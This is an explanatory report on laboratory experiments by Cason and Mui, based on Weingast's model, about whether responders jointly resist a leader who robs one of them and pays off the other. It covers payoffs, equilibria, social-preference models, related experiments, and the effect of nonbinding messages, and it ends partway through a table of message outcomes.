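# Laboratory experiments on collective resistance to divide-and-conquer exploitation

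## The three-player resistance game and what self-interest predicts

Divide-and-conquer exploitation means taking from one party while paying another not to resist, so that the two don't unite against the taker. Economists study it in the laboratory with a three-player game. One player, the leader, can take money from one of the other two, the responders, and give part of it to the other. The responders can stop this only if both pay to oppose it, and the one who received a share would earn more by not opposing it. Participants play for real money, usually many times, and the experimenters count how often leaders take and how often responders resist together. If everyone cared only about their own earnings, nobody would resist in a single encounter. Some people do resist, but in most versions of the experiment they do so too rarely to make exploitation unprofitable, and playing repeatedly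 with the same partners does little by itself to change that.

The game comes from political economy. People have little reason to produce or invest where a ruler can confiscate wealth without consequence, so economists who study development want to know what restrains rulers. In an influential answer, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1995) argued in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that thriving markets need a political foundation that limits the state's ability to confiscate. Written limits do not enforce themselves, however, and Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argued that democracy is stable only where officials find it in their own interest to respect the limits on their behaviour. Officials have that interest if citizens would act together against anyone who oversteps. Citizens therefore face a coordination problem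 in policing a ruler, with "asymmetries difficult to resolve in a decentralized manner", because the ruler can rob one group and bribe another with the proceeds. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, reduced the problem to a sovereign and two citizens, who are also the players in the laboratory game.

The economists Timothy Cason of Purdue University and Vai-Lam Mui of Monash University ran laboratory experiments on the model. *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007) studied single encounters, with and without messages between the responders. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012) added repeated play. Cason and Mui had in mind rulers such as Mobutu, formerly of the Congo, who is a standard example of divide-and-conquer, but they note that the same structure occurs elsewhere.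 A defendant can offer plaintiffs different settlements so that together they accept less than their claims are worth. A firm can give one union good terms and another poor ones. Several American airlines used the bankruptcy courts to press particular unions for concessions, and some of the unions responded by forming an organisation across occupations and airlines.

### Moves and payoffs

The leader moves first and has four options: take from neither responder, from A alone, from B alone, or from both. Taking from at least one of them is a transgression, and the transgression rate is the share of periods in which leaders transgress. In a divide-and-conquer transgression, the leader takes from one responder, the victim, and gives part of the proceeds to the other, the beneficiary. Both responders see what the leader has done. Each then decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether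 to challenge, which costs money, or to acquiesce. If both challenge, which is called joint resistance, they defeat the leader. Otherwise the leader's choice stands.

These are the standard payoffs, in the units that Cason and Mui used:

| Leader's choice | Responders' choices | Leader | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes from neither | Both acquiesce | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| Takes from A, gives B a share | Both acquiesce | 8 | 2 | 9 | 19 |
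| Takes from B, gives A a share | Both acquiesce | 8 | 9 | 2 | 19 |
| Takes from both | Both acquiesce | 12 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Any of the four | Both challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The payoffs follow from a few rules. Each transgression takes 6 from its victim. The leader receives 3 and the other 3 is lost, representing the waste that confiscation causes in a real economy. In a divide-and-conquer transgression, the leader passes 1 of his 3 to the beneficiary and keeps 2, which raises his payoff from 6 to 8. Challenging costs 1 whether it succeeds or fails. A responder who challenges alone loses 1 and changes nothing else, so a victim drops from 2 to 1 and a beneficiary from 9 to 8. When both challenge, the leader ends with nothing and each responder ends with 7, the original 8 minus the cost of challenging.

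The last column shows that joint resistance produces the lowest total of any outcome, lower even than letting the leader rob both responders. Its social value is as a deterrent, because a leader who expects it will leave both responders alone, and that outcome has the highest total.

### A single encounter

Game theorists solve this kind of game backwards, starting with the last decision. Suppose that the leader has taken from A and given B a share, and that B cares only about her own earnings. If A acquiesces, B gets 9 by acquiescing and 8 by challenging. If A challenges, B gets 9 by acquiescing and 7 by challenging. B earns more by acquiescing in both cases, so she acquiesces. A can predict this and acquiesces too, because challenging alone would leave A with 1 instead of 2. The leader can also predict this, so he transgresses and earns 8 instead of the 6 he would have earned by holding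 back.

The two responders give in for different reasons. B loses by challenging, whatever A does. A's best choice depends on whether B will join. If A thinks that B will join with probability p, challenging gives A an expected payoff of 7p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 6p, while acquiescing gives a sure 2, so challenging is better when p is above one in six. A small chance of support is therefore enough to make resistance worthwhile for the victim, but A gives in because a self-interested B is certain not to join.

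The payment to B has less to do with her standing aside than the word "bribe" suggests. If the leader could take from A and keep everything, B would have 8 by standing aside and 7 by joining a successful challenge, so she would still stand aside if she cared only about money. Paying her a share widens that margin from 1 to 2, which may matter a good deal if some beneficiaries have motives other than money.

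B could promise to resist, but the promise should have no effect in this game because it is cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send and not binding. B loses nothing by announcing that she will challenge and gains nothing by actually challenging, so A has no reason to believe her. Cason and Mui therefore took self-interest to predict that messages between responders would not change the rate of transgression. An enforceable contract could make joint resistance worthwhile for both responders. It gains A, the victim, 5 and costs B, the beneficiary, 2, so A could pay B 3 to take part and both would be better off. However, the game gives them no way to enforce such a deal.

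If the leader takes from both responders, their incentives change because neither has a share to protect. Each gets 7 if both challenge, 2 if neither does, and 1 after challenging alone, so each wants to challenge only if they expect the other to. This is a stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. It has two stable outcomes, joint resistance and no resistance, and self-interest alone does not determine which one the players will reach. Talk could plausibly help, since both responders would gain from resisting together. A leader who foresees this can remove their common interest by taking from only one of them.

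In the laboratory, leaders seem to have learned this quickly. Across all the treatments Cason and Mui analysed, nearly half of the attempts to take from both responders came in the first ten periods, and the responders jointly resisted 69 percent of those early attempts. At that rate, taking from both earns a leader an average of about 3.7 (12 × 0.31), well below the 6 from taking nothing. After the tenth period, 95.5 percent of all transgressions were divide-and-conquer.

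An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If the game is played once and players do not randomise, it has three equilibria. In one, the leader takes from both responders, expecting that they will fail to coordinate. In the other two, he takes from A alone or from B alone, and nobody resists. The leader takes something in all three, although the players would earn the most in total if he took nothing. The first experiment, by Cason and Mui, came close to this prediction when the responders could not communicate, with leaders leaving both responders alone in 7 percent of cases.

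### How much resistance would deter a leader

If players are self-interested, the predicted rate of joint resistance to a divide-and-conquer transgression is zero. Whether a positive rate helps the victims depends on how it affects the leader's expected payoff from transgressing.

Let q be the probability that both responders challenge. A divide-and-conquer transgression then earns the leader 8 with probability 1 − q and nothing with probability q, which is 8(1 − q) on average. Taking from neither earns him 6, provided that nobody challenges a leader who has taken nothing. That proviso is reasonable for self-interested responders, since in that case a challenge leaves the challenger 1 worse off whatever the other responder does. The two choices pay the same when

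8(1 − q) = 6, that is, when q = 0.25.

This 25 percent is the break-even resistance rate. Below it, the leader earns more on average by exploiting. At a joint resistance rate of 10 percent, he still earns an average of 7.2 per transgression, a fifth more than he would earn by restraint. Excluding the first twenty periods, Cason and Mui found an average rate of 7.1 percent in the single-encounter experiments without messages, which leaves the leader about 7.4 per transgression.

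Lone challenges don't affect this calculation, because the leader still collects his 8. Even if victims challenged every time, beneficiaries would have to join them in a quarter of all cases before exploitation stopped paying. The beneficiary's choice is therefore the most important one to observe in all of these experiments. It takes more opposition to deter a leader who takes from both responders, since 12(1 − q) falls to 6 only at 50 percent, but he also gives both of them a reason to challenge.

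The threshold assumes that the leader cares only about average earnings. A leader who fears ending a period with nothing, or who feels some guilt about taking, would stop at a lower rate of resistance. The threshold is higher for a leader who expects resistance even when he does not exploit anyone, because he gains less from holding back. The threshold also covers only a single period. When the same people play repeatedly, one act of resistance can change what the leader expects next, and a leader may accept a loss now to break the responders' will to resist.

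### Repetition without a known end

Weingast's own remedy was repetition. Suppose the same leader and two responders play the game forever, and each values a payoff in the next period at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of the same payoff now. The discount factor can represent the players' patience or the probability that there will be a next period.

Cason and Mui restate the strategies that let Weingast's players prevent every transgression. As long as neither responder has ever let a transgression pass, the leader takes nothing, and both responders would challenge a transgression against either of them. If one ever acquiesces, the leader takes from both in every later period and neither resists. Game theorists call these trigger strategies because a single lapse permanently changes how everyone plays.

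The player most tempted to lapse is the beneficiary. Suppose that the leader breaks the peace, takes from A and offers B a share. A will challenge. If B challenges too, she gets 7 now, and peace returns with 8 in every later period. If she acquiesces, she gets 9 now and 2 in every later period. A stream of payoffs of size x that begins next period is worth xδ/(1 − δ) today, so B does at least as well by challenging when

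7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Collecting terms gives 6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives 8δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least 1/4. At exactly 1/4 B is indifferent, and above it she strictly prefers to resist. Resisting means giving up 2 today to protect a difference of 6 in every later period, so she would have to be very impatient not to resist.

The other players do not need to be patient. The victim earns 7 instead of 2 this period by challenging, and also gains in later periods. The leader knows that a transgression will earn him 0 this period, while restraint will earn him 6. The threat is also credible, because play after a lapse follows one of the three equilibria of the single encounter. Once everyone expects the leader to take from both responders and neither responder to resist, no player can do better by deviating alone. The threat is still harsh,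 because it punishes the victim who challenged as heavily as the beneficiary who did not.

In the open-ended treatment of the 2012 experiments, each period had a 7/8 chance of leading to another, so δ is 0.875 for a subject who cares only about total earnings, and the expected number of further periods is 7. Under Weingast's strategies, a beneficiary who resists can expect 7 + 8 × 7 = 63 over the rest of the match, compared with 9 + 2 × 7 = 23 if she takes the leader's money. If repetition failed to stop exploitation under those conditions, impatience would not explain it.

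The theory also offers a different explanation, since Cason and Mui note that permanent exploitation is another equilibrium of the endless game. In this equilibrium, the leader takes from A in every period, whatever has happened before, and both responders always acquiesce unless he takes from both of them at once. Either responder would lose 1 by challenging alone and would change nothing. The leader earns 8 per period, compared with 6 if he showed restraint and 0 if he took from both, so he has no reason to change. This holds however patient the players are.

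B earns more under permanent exploitation of A than under peace, 9 a period against 8. In Weingast's equilibrium she defends A only because she expects the leader to end up robbing her too if she doesn't. Without that expectation, she does better by siding with the leader. Patience makes peace possible, but it does not determine whether B should expect peace or exploitation, and A and B have opposite preferences between the two. The leader and the responders can also base their actions on what has happened before. In Weingast's account the responders do this to hold each other to resistance, but a leader could do it as well, for instance by turning on a beneficiary who has challenged him.

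Even when players know which period is last, self-interest does not predict a single outcome, because the resistance game has several equilibria when played once. Players can therefore reward or punish earlier behavior through the equilibrium they play in the last period. Many other games have only one equilibrium in the last period, so players cannot do this, and cooperation unravels from the end. In the resistance game, a player earns 9 as the beneficiary in the last period and 2 as the victim. This difference of 7 exceeds the 2 that a beneficiary gives up by joining a successful challenge one period earlier. Cason and Mui draw on a general result by the economists Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna, which implies that players can sustain the peaceful outcome up to the second-to-last period.

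A claim that people resist "more than predicted" therefore needs a benchmark. Self-interested players who meet only once should never jointly resist divide-and-conquer, and talking should not change that. In repeated play, the same assumptions allow complete peace, permanent exploitation of one responder, and many outcomes in between, so neither resistance nor its absence can refute self-interest. Experimenters can still compare the repeated game with the single encounter, holding everything else fixed, or compare resistance in either one with the 25 percent level at which leaders would start to lose money.

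### The common laboratory procedure

Cason and Mui recruited students at two large universities, Purdue in the United States and Monash in Australia, by e-mail, web page and classroom announcement. In 42 sessions, 378 people played the repeated games. As a baseline, Cason and Mui reused data they had reported in 2007 from another 144 people, who played the single-encounter versions. Nobody took part in more than one session.

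The instructions used neutral wording. "Person 1" chose one of four "earnings squares" labelled A to D, and "Persons 2 and 3" then each chose X or Y, with no mention of leaders, victims or resistance. This wording keeps the experimenter from hinting at which choice is the decent one. It also removes the loyalties and grievances that might lead a real beneficiary to resist or acquiesce. Leaders and responders kept their roles for the whole session, so no leader experienced being a victim. Which responder was the victim depended on the leader and could change from one period to the next. After every period, all three members of a group learned what everyone had done and earned, and they wrote their own results on a record sheet.

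A session ran for at least 48 periods and lasted between 75 minutes and two and a half hours. Subjects earned "experimental francs" in every period and exchanged the total for cash at the end, typically US$25 to US$40 at Purdue and A$30 to A$60 at Monash. Payoffs were mostly between 2 and 9 francs a period over some fifty periods, so one franc was probably worth around ten American cents. On that estimate, a beneficiary who joined a successful challenge gave up about twenty cents. Subjects faced real incentives dozens of times, but each act of resistance cost them little money, and the rates measured at these stakes may not hold where people who oppose a leader lose their jobs or worse.

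Cason and Mui used random matching to approximate a single encounter while still collecting many decisions from each person. They regrouped the subjects in each of the fifty periods and stressed this in the instructions. Each session had three leaders and six responders, so any two responders could expect to be in the same group in about ten periods. They had little means of building a relationship, but they did learn what the people around them tended to do. Decisions within a session are therefore not independent, and the statistical tests on the random-matching data treat each session as a single observation. There are eight such sessions without messages and eight with them, and behaviour differed a good deal between sessions, so the tests will reliably detect only fairly large differences between treatments.

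## Why a favoured player would refuse the leader's payment

In the treatments that Cason and Mui compared, beneficiaries of a divide-and-conquer transgression challenged the leader about 10 to 30 percent of the time, and victims about 30 to 60 percent. A self-interested victim may challenge in the hope that the beneficiary will too. The beneficiary's choice is harder to explain, because even a successful challenge lowers her payoff from 9 to 7, and in a single encounter she gets no later benefit to make up for the loss.

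Economists explain choices like hers by social preferences, meaning that people care about other people's payoffs or conduct as well as their own earnings. Social preferences include several motives, and some of those best known from other experiments do not lead to resistance in this game. The calculations below show this by putting the standard payoffs into the published formulas. They are original to this report unless credited to Cason and Mui.

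Four outcomes matter to the beneficiary. In the table, b is how strongly she dislikes being ahead of others, and a is how much she would pay to take one unit away from a leader who has transgressed.

| Outcome | Leader | Other responder | Beneficiary | Her valuation if she dislikes inequality | Her valuation if she is angry at the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader takes nothing | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 − b | 8 |
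| Leader takes, nobody challenges | 8 | 2 | 9 | 9 − 4b | 9 − 8a |
| Leader takes, only the victim challenges | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9 − 4.5b | 9 − 8a |
| Leader takes, both challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 − 3.5b | 7 |

### Dislike of unequal incomes

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) proposed that people dislike earning less than others and also dislike, usually less strongly, earning more. In a group of three, their formula takes a person's own payoff and subtracts half of a coefficient α for every unit that someone else earns above her, and half of a coefficient b (β in the paper) for every unit that she earns above someone else. The beneficiary doesn't earn less than anyone else in any of the four outcomes, so only b matters here.

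If nobody challenges, she is 1 ahead of the leader and 7 ahead of the victim, so the outcome is worth 9 − 4b to her. If both challenge, she is level with the victim and 7 ahead of the leader, which is worth 7 − 3.5b. She prefers joint resistance when

7 − 3.5b > 9 − 4b, that is, when b > 4.

Fehr and Schmidt keep b below 1. In a two-player game, a person with b equal to 1 would already be willing to give up a unit of her own money to reduce her lead by one unit, and few people seem to be like that. Even if the victim is certain to challenge, b must be above 2, twice Fehr and Schmidt's limit, before the beneficiary should join, because acquiescing would then leave the victim with 1 instead of 2 and would be worth 9 − 4.5b to the beneficiary.

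Resistance does little for equality because it greatly reduces the leader's payoff. A beneficiary who resists gives up 2 to eliminate a lead of 7 over the victim, but ends up with a lead of 7 over the leader.

She may still wish that the leader had taken nothing. That outcome is worth 8 − b to her, which exceeds 9 − 4b when b is greater than 1/3. From earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt judged that about 40 percent of people have a b of around 0.6. For such a person, the outcome in which the leader takes nothing is worth 7.4, unresisted exploitation of the other responder 6.6, and joint resistance 4.9. She would never resist if she met the leader only once. If she expected to meet him again, she might give up 1.7 now to gain 0.8 in each later period in which he held back, and three such periods would make up for the loss. Inequality aversion can therefore explain resistance as a way to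 influence the leader's future conduct, provided that he responds by stopping and not by targeting her instead.

Random matching weakens this motive without removing it. Each session had three leaders, so a responder met the same one in about a third of the periods, and even a purely selfish responder could gain from making him more cautious. If leaders choose their victims at random, she earns 9 half of the time and 2 the other half, an average of 5.5, compared with 8 from a leader who takes nothing. Giving up 2 today would pay off if it led to one more meeting in which the leader takes nothing, which is worth an extra 2.5 on average. But she would be tempted to leave resistance to the other five responders, who benefit from it as much as she does, and one act of resistance may not change a leader's behaviour. Still, a low rate of resistance in these sessions does not clearly show that anyone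 has social preferences.

### Concern for the total and for the poorest

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) put less weight on gaps between people. In the basic version of their model, people care about their own payoff, the lowest payoff in the group and the group's total. These motives explain a good deal of generosity in simple laboratory games, but in this game all of them count against resistance. Compared with quiet exploitation, joint resistance lowers the beneficiary's own payoff from 9 to 7, the lowest payoff from 2 to 0 (the leader is now the poorest) and the total from 19 to 14, so no choice of weights can make her resist. The same is true if the victim is going to challenge anyway, since the lowest payoff then falls from 1 to 0 and the total from 18 to 14.

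As with inequality aversion, the result changes if she can influence what the leader does next. When he takes nothing, she earns 1 less than as a beneficiary, but the lowest payoff is 4 higher and the total is 3 higher. Suppose that she puts weight w on the social goal and 1 − w on her own payoff, and that the social goal puts weight d on the lowest payoff and 1 − d on the total. She prefers that the leader take nothing when w exceeds 1/(4 + d), which lies between 1/5 and 1/4. This modest weight on the social goal has no effect on her choice in a single encounter.

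The beneficiary's concern for the leader keeps her from resisting. Charness and Rabin also have a fuller model in which people care less about those who have behaved badly. If the beneficiary gives the leader's payoff no weight and the victim is challenging, joining the victim raises the lower of the two responders' payoffs from 1 to 7 and their combined payoff from 10 to 14. She should then join when w exceeds 1/(3 + d), which is between 1/4 and 1/3. Someone with ordinary concern for others would therefore resist, but only once she had stopped caring about the leader's payoff.

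### Anger at the leader

Cason and Mui go further and assume that some responders want the leader to lose. In their model, a responder with social preferences disapproves of a transgression, and her utility falls as the transgressing leader's income rises. Their general formula allows the trade-off between her money and his to change as the amounts change. In the simplest, linear case, she subtracts a times the leader's payoff from her own, so acquiescing is worth 9 − 8a and joint resistance is worth 7 − 0. She prefers to resist when

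7 > 9 − 8a, that is, when a > 1/4.

By giving up 2 she costs the leader 8, so each unit she takes away from him costs her a quarter of a unit. (The break-even resistance rate is also 25 percent, but the two numbers agree only because of the particular payoffs in this game.)

The leader's gift to her matters more if she is angry with him than if she is only self-interested. If he shared nothing, joining a successful challenge would cost her 1 and him 9, so an a of just over 1/9 would be enough to make her join. Passing on a single unit more than doubles the anger needed to turn her against him.

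She also has to believe that the victim will challenge, because if he does not, she loses 1 and the leader keeps his 8. If v is the probability that the victim challenges, challenging is worthwhile for her when v exceeds 1/(8a − 1). A beneficiary whose a is barely above 1/4 must be almost certain that the victim will challenge. If her a is 3/8, v must exceed 1/2, and if her a is 1/2, v must exceed 1/3.

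Cason and Mui took this approach from Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2006), *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, but made an important change. In the original model, how much a person values another player's income depends on her emotional state, which is positive when she is grateful and negative when she is resentful. That state depends partly on status and partly on how the other player has treated her. Cox and colleagues measure treatment by comparing the most she can guarantee herself after the other player's move with a neutral benchmark. If the benchmark is the 8 that a responder gets from a leader who takes nothing, the victim, who can guarantee himself only 2, has been treated 6 worse. The beneficiary, who can guarantee herself 9, has been treated 1 better and should feel slightly grateful.

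In Cason and Mui's version of the model, responders react to a transgressing leader only with disapproval, whichever of them he has robbed. The beneficiary is therefore indignant on the victim's behalf. The original model by Cox and colleagues neither supports nor excludes this reaction, because it has only two players and so no third party to be indignant for. If a real beneficiary feels both gratitude and indignation, the gratitude has to be subtracted from the indignation before the result is compared with 1/4.

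Sympathy for the victim, like anger at the leader, could lead a beneficiary to resist. Suppose she values each unit of the victim's income at s units of her own and is indifferent to the leader's income. Joining a victim who is already challenging raises his payoff from 1 to 7, so she prefers to join when 6s is greater than 2, or s is above 1/3. Someone who feels both anger and sympathy will resist when 8a + 6s is greater than 2, so slightly more than half the amount of each that would be required alone is enough. The two motives cannot be separated in the standard game, because joint resistance always both punishes the leader and rescues the victim. Cason and Mui point out that their main theoretical results do not depend on separating them, since the results hold for any preferences under which a social type wants the transgression defeated.

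Cason and Mui's evidence for social preferences comes mostly from the effect of messages, since a promise to resist should not change how people behave if they care only about money. Mary Rigdon and Smith (2010) studied the same game in a University of Michigan working paper on solidarity and reputation building. According to Cason and Mui, that study replicated the finding that communication reduces transgression, and its new treatments gave further evidence that social preferences matter.

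### When responders don't know each other's motives

A group with enough angry people may still fail to resist, because its members may not know who else is angry. Cason and Mui model this with two types of responder. Standard types care only about their own money, while social types also want a transgressing leader to lose. Each responder knows her own type but not the other's, which game theorists call private information, though both know how common each type is.

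Standard beneficiaries always acquiesce. The others' choices depend on what they expect. In the good equilibrium, victims of both types challenge, and so do social beneficiaries. A standard victim challenges only if his chance of support is better than one in six. Only social beneficiaries support him, so social types must make up more than a sixth of the population. A social victim will challenge at a lower chance because he also enjoys the leader's defeat. If a is 1/2, a one-in-ten chance is enough.

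In the bad equilibrium, nobody challenges. A victim who expects no help is right to give in, and a social beneficiary who expects him to give in is right to keep her 9. This can happen even if everyone knows that she is a social type, because her preferences turn the encounter into another stag hunt. Both responders would be better off in the good equilibrium, but neither can get there alone. Uncertainty about types makes this worse, since the victim cannot tell whether the beneficiary would join him if she trusted him to challenge or would never join him.

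A low rate of joint resistance could therefore occur because there are few social types, or because there are many who expect each other not to resist, so it does not show that few people would like to resist.

Even the good equilibrium does not always protect victims. In it, the probability of joint resistance equals the share of social types in the population. If that share is more than a sixth but less than the break-even 25 percent, the responders coordinate as well as their motives allow, but exploitation is still profitable for the leader.

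Most sessions without messages fell well short of the good equilibrium. In the linear case, the joint resistance rate should be above 16.7 percent when people play that equilibrium. After the first twenty periods, only one of the eight random-matching sessions reached that level, with a rate of 23.7 percent. The next highest rate was 15.0 percent, and in two sessions responders never jointly resisted.

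Cason and Mui derive a third equilibrium, in which some players randomise. In the linear case, beneficiaries then challenge one time in six overall, which keeps standard victims indifferent about challenging. If victims challenged 43 percent of the time, joint resistance would occur in about 7.1 percent of cases, which is the average they observed. Both challenge rates lie within the broad ranges they report across all treatments. This is a weak test because the model has three equilibria and there is no direct measure of how many subjects are social types, so it could fit many other results. The model also correctly implies that victims challenge more often than beneficiaries, but anyone would expect that from the payoffs alone.

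### Standing up for third parties in other games

Evidence on whether people have the required indignation has to come from elsewhere, and much of it is discouraging. The games most similar to the resistance game are three-player versions of the ultimatum game. In the ordinary ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. Many people reject low offers, which shows that they will pay to punish someone who has treated them badly. Adding a third player lets experimenters test whether people will also pay when someone else is treated badly.

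Güth and van Damme (1998), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, studied an ultimatum game with a third player who had no decision to make. In their experiment with 216 students at Tilburg, a proposer divided 120 points among himself, a responder and this passive player, and everyone got nothing if the responder rejected the division. When responders could see the whole division, proposers soon settled on giving them about 40 points and the passive player about 10, keeping about 70. In the groups that rotated through different information conditions, responders rejected only one of 108 fully visible proposals, and Güth and van Damme could not attribute any rejection to the passive player's low share.

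The proposer in that game behaves much like a leader who divides and conquers, treating the player with a veto decently at the expense of the one without. But defending the third player cost more there. A responder who rejected the division gave up 40 points to take 70 from the proposer, or about 0.57 per point taken, more than twice the cost per point in the resistance game. She also destroyed the third player's 10 points, whereas a beneficiary who joins a successful challenge makes the victim better off. A responder with an a of 0.4, or one moved mainly by sympathy, could therefore accept the unfair division and still join a challenge against a leader.

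In *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, Kagel and Wolfe (2000) varied what the third player received after a rejection. A proposer divided $15 among three people, and one of the other two was then chosen at random to accept or reject the division. If the responder rejected it, both the proposer and the responder got nothing, but the remaining player received a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. The four sessions had 117 subjects in total and ten rounds each.

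The $12 prize should have eliminated almost all rejections by people who dislike inequality. Suppose the proposer offers $3 to each of the others and keeps $9. Accepting is worth 3 − 3α to the responder, because she is $6 behind the proposer. Rejecting is worth −6α, because she earns nothing and is $12 behind the third player. She should therefore accept whatever the value of α. But responders rejected 22 percent of all offers with the $12 prize, compared with 21 percent with no prize, 15 percent with $1 and 18 percent with $3. Kagel and Wolfe then ran a session with 21 people in which the third player lost $10 after a rejection. Responders rejected 14 percent of offers, which was not significantly different from the other sessions after allowing for the size of the offers.

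These responders reacted to what the proposer had offered them and paid very little attention to whether the third player stood to gain a lot or lose money. Kagel and Wolfe suggest that people react differently to a payoff gap when someone creates it with a deliberately low offer than when it arises as a by-product. The responders' behaviour fits anger at the leader much better than inequality aversion, but this is anger about their own treatment, which a beneficiary has no reason to feel. The experiment provides less evidence about defending others, because 71 percent of proposers' offers gave the two other players equal amounts.

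Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, found more concern for others when both of the other players could act. Either responder alone could reduce the proposer's earnings to zero by rejecting the offer. Responders stated in advance which of many possible divisions they would accept, which revealed their attitude to offers that proposers rarely make. About half of them considered only their own share. The other half also considered the other responder's share. Some of these rejected offers that gave the other responder too little, as a beneficiary who resists does, while others rejected offers that gave her too much. Only one responder's behaviour fully matched either of the two models of inequality aversion tested.

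Rejections also depended on what they did to the other responder. Depending on the treatment, a rejection left the other responder with nothing, left her share untouched, or gave her the rejecting player's share on top of her own. Rejections fell significantly in the last treatment, so some people were less willing to punish the proposer when doing so would put the other responder far ahead of them. A beneficiary in the resistance game doesn't have this reason to hold back, because joint resistance leaves both responders with 7.

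Riedl and Výrašteková also describe an earlier experiment by Okada and Riedl that resembles divide-and-conquer even more closely. The proposer could bargain with only one of the two responders and shut out the other. Proposers readily did this when it earned them more, and the remaining responder did not punish them for it.

The best evidence for indignation comes from experiments on third-party punishment. In *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004), one player had 100 points and could give any part of them to a second player who had none. A third player watched and could spend some of her own 50 points to punish the first player, who lost 3 points for each point she spent. About 60 percent of the observers punished when the first player gave away less than half, and they punished more severely the less he gave. By the linear calculation, people willing to spend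 a third of a point for every point they take away should also be willing to spend the quarter that resistance costs a beneficiary.

Yet beneficiaries challenge much less often than 60 percent of the time, and the differences between the games suggest why. The observer had received nothing from the person she punished. She could choose how much to spend and be sure of success acting alone, whereas a beneficiary has to pay a fixed price and hope for the victim's support. Some observers may also have punished out of envy rather than indignation, since a player who kept all 100 points was far richer than they were. A beneficiary has no such motive, because at 9 she is the richest person in her group.

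In all these games, the favoured player at worst tolerates harm that somebody else has done. Abbink and Doğan (2019), in *How to choose your victim*, studied whether people will do the harm themselves. In their mobbing game, each member of a group may nominate one other member or nobody. If all the others nominate the same person, he loses his payoff and they gain. Groups that played repeatedly often coordinated on a victim, even when the gains were modest, and larger gains made this more likely. Abbink and Doğan found no evidence that people joined in because they feared becoming the victim.

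Protecting someone is easier in the mobbing game than in the resistance game. The nomination must be unanimous, so any other member can save the victim by abstaining, and she loses only her share of the gain. She does not need to trust anyone or pay for a challenge that might fail. When a group succeeds in mobbing someone, none of the other members was willing to give up that share to protect the victim. Some beneficiaries in the resistance game may likewise see nothing to be indignant about, in which case reassuring them about the victim's intentions would not lead them to challenge.

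## One-word messages in single encounters

In their 2007 experiments, Cason and Mui let each responder send the other a single nonbinding statement of intent before deciding whether to challenge. These messages should increase resistance if beneficiaries acquiesce because they doubt that the victim will challenge, but should have no effect if beneficiaries are content with the leader's payment.

Each responder's message was X or Y, the neutral labels for the two actions. Both responders sent their messages at the same time, so neither could reply, bargain or explain. Cason and Mui varied whether the messages came before or after the leader's choice and whether the leader could read them. They matched participants randomly throughout.

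Cason and Mui found that leaders left both responders alone in 7 percent of cases without messages and in 25 to 37 percent with them, depending on when responders sent them. The 25 percent figure matches the sessions in which responders wrote to each other after the leader's choice, so the 37 percent figure must come from sessions in which they wrote before it.

The payoffs may explain the difference. Before the leader moves, neither responder knows which of them he will rob. If he picks one at random, each gets 5.5 on average, so both would prefer the 8 they get if he holds back. Once he has moved, the beneficiary has 9 and, if self-interested, no longer wants him deterred. Responders therefore have more reason to mean a promise made before the leader moves, although it is no more binding than one made afterwards.

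### Private messages after the leader's choice

Cason and Mui give the most detail on the version in which responders exchanged private messages after seeing what the leader had done. The leader knew about this exchange but never saw the messages.

After the first twenty periods, joint resistance to divide-and-conquer averaged 14.8 percent, about double the 7.1 percent in the baseline. The transgression rate fell from 92.5 to 75.3 percent. Both changes contradict the prediction based on self-interest.

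The resistance rate was still well below the break-even rate of 25 percent. At 14.8 percent resistance, a divide-and-conquer transgression earns the leader 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 in the baseline and 6 for leaving both responders alone. Messages removed about two-fifths of the profit from exploitation, but a leader who cared only about average earnings should still have exploited the responders.

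The fall in transgression is statistically firmer than the rise in resistance. Cason and Mui use a rank test to check whether sessions with messages tend to rank lower or higher than those without. The fall in transgression is significant at the 5 percent level, but the rise in joint resistance is not, because resistance rates varied so much between sessions. With messages, the rates ranged from 1.2 to 43.1 percent, and excluding the highest session would bring the average to 10.8 percent.

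Why did leaders hold back if exploitation still paid? Part of the answer is that resistance was concentrated in a few sessions. Cason and Mui list resistance and transgression separately, but each session has 90 leader decisions after period twenty, and working back from the percentages to whole numbers of cases gives a probable pairing:

| Joint resistance | Transgression rate | Leader's average from a divide-and-conquer transgression |
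|---|---|---|
| 43.1% | 56.7% | 4.6 |
| 24.3% | 77.8% | 6.1 |
| 21.2% | 37.8% | 6.3 |
| 12.7% | 87.8% | 7.0 |
| 8.5% | 65.6% | 7.3 |
| 4.8% | 93.3% | 7.6 |
| 2.6% | 86.7% | 7.8 |
| 1.2% | 96.7% | 7.9 |

Exploitation lost money only in the first session. In the second and third it earned barely more than restraint, so a leader who disliked the risk of ending a period with nothing had good reason to stop exploiting. Leaders in the third session mostly did stop. In most of the other sessions, leaders had little to fear and seem to have known it. The fifth session is harder to explain, because leaders held back a third of the time even though responders rarely defeated them. They may have been cautious or fair-minded, or may have remembered losses from the first twenty periods.

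### Whose announcement mattered

Cason and Mui also counted how often joint resistance followed each combination of messages. The counts cover 890 divide-and-conquer transgressions, including those in the early periods.

| Who announced resistance | Cases | Joint resistance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 141 | 0 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 443 | 5 | 1.1% |
| Only the beneficiary | 78 | 9 | 11.5% |
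| Both | 228 | 110 | 48.2% |

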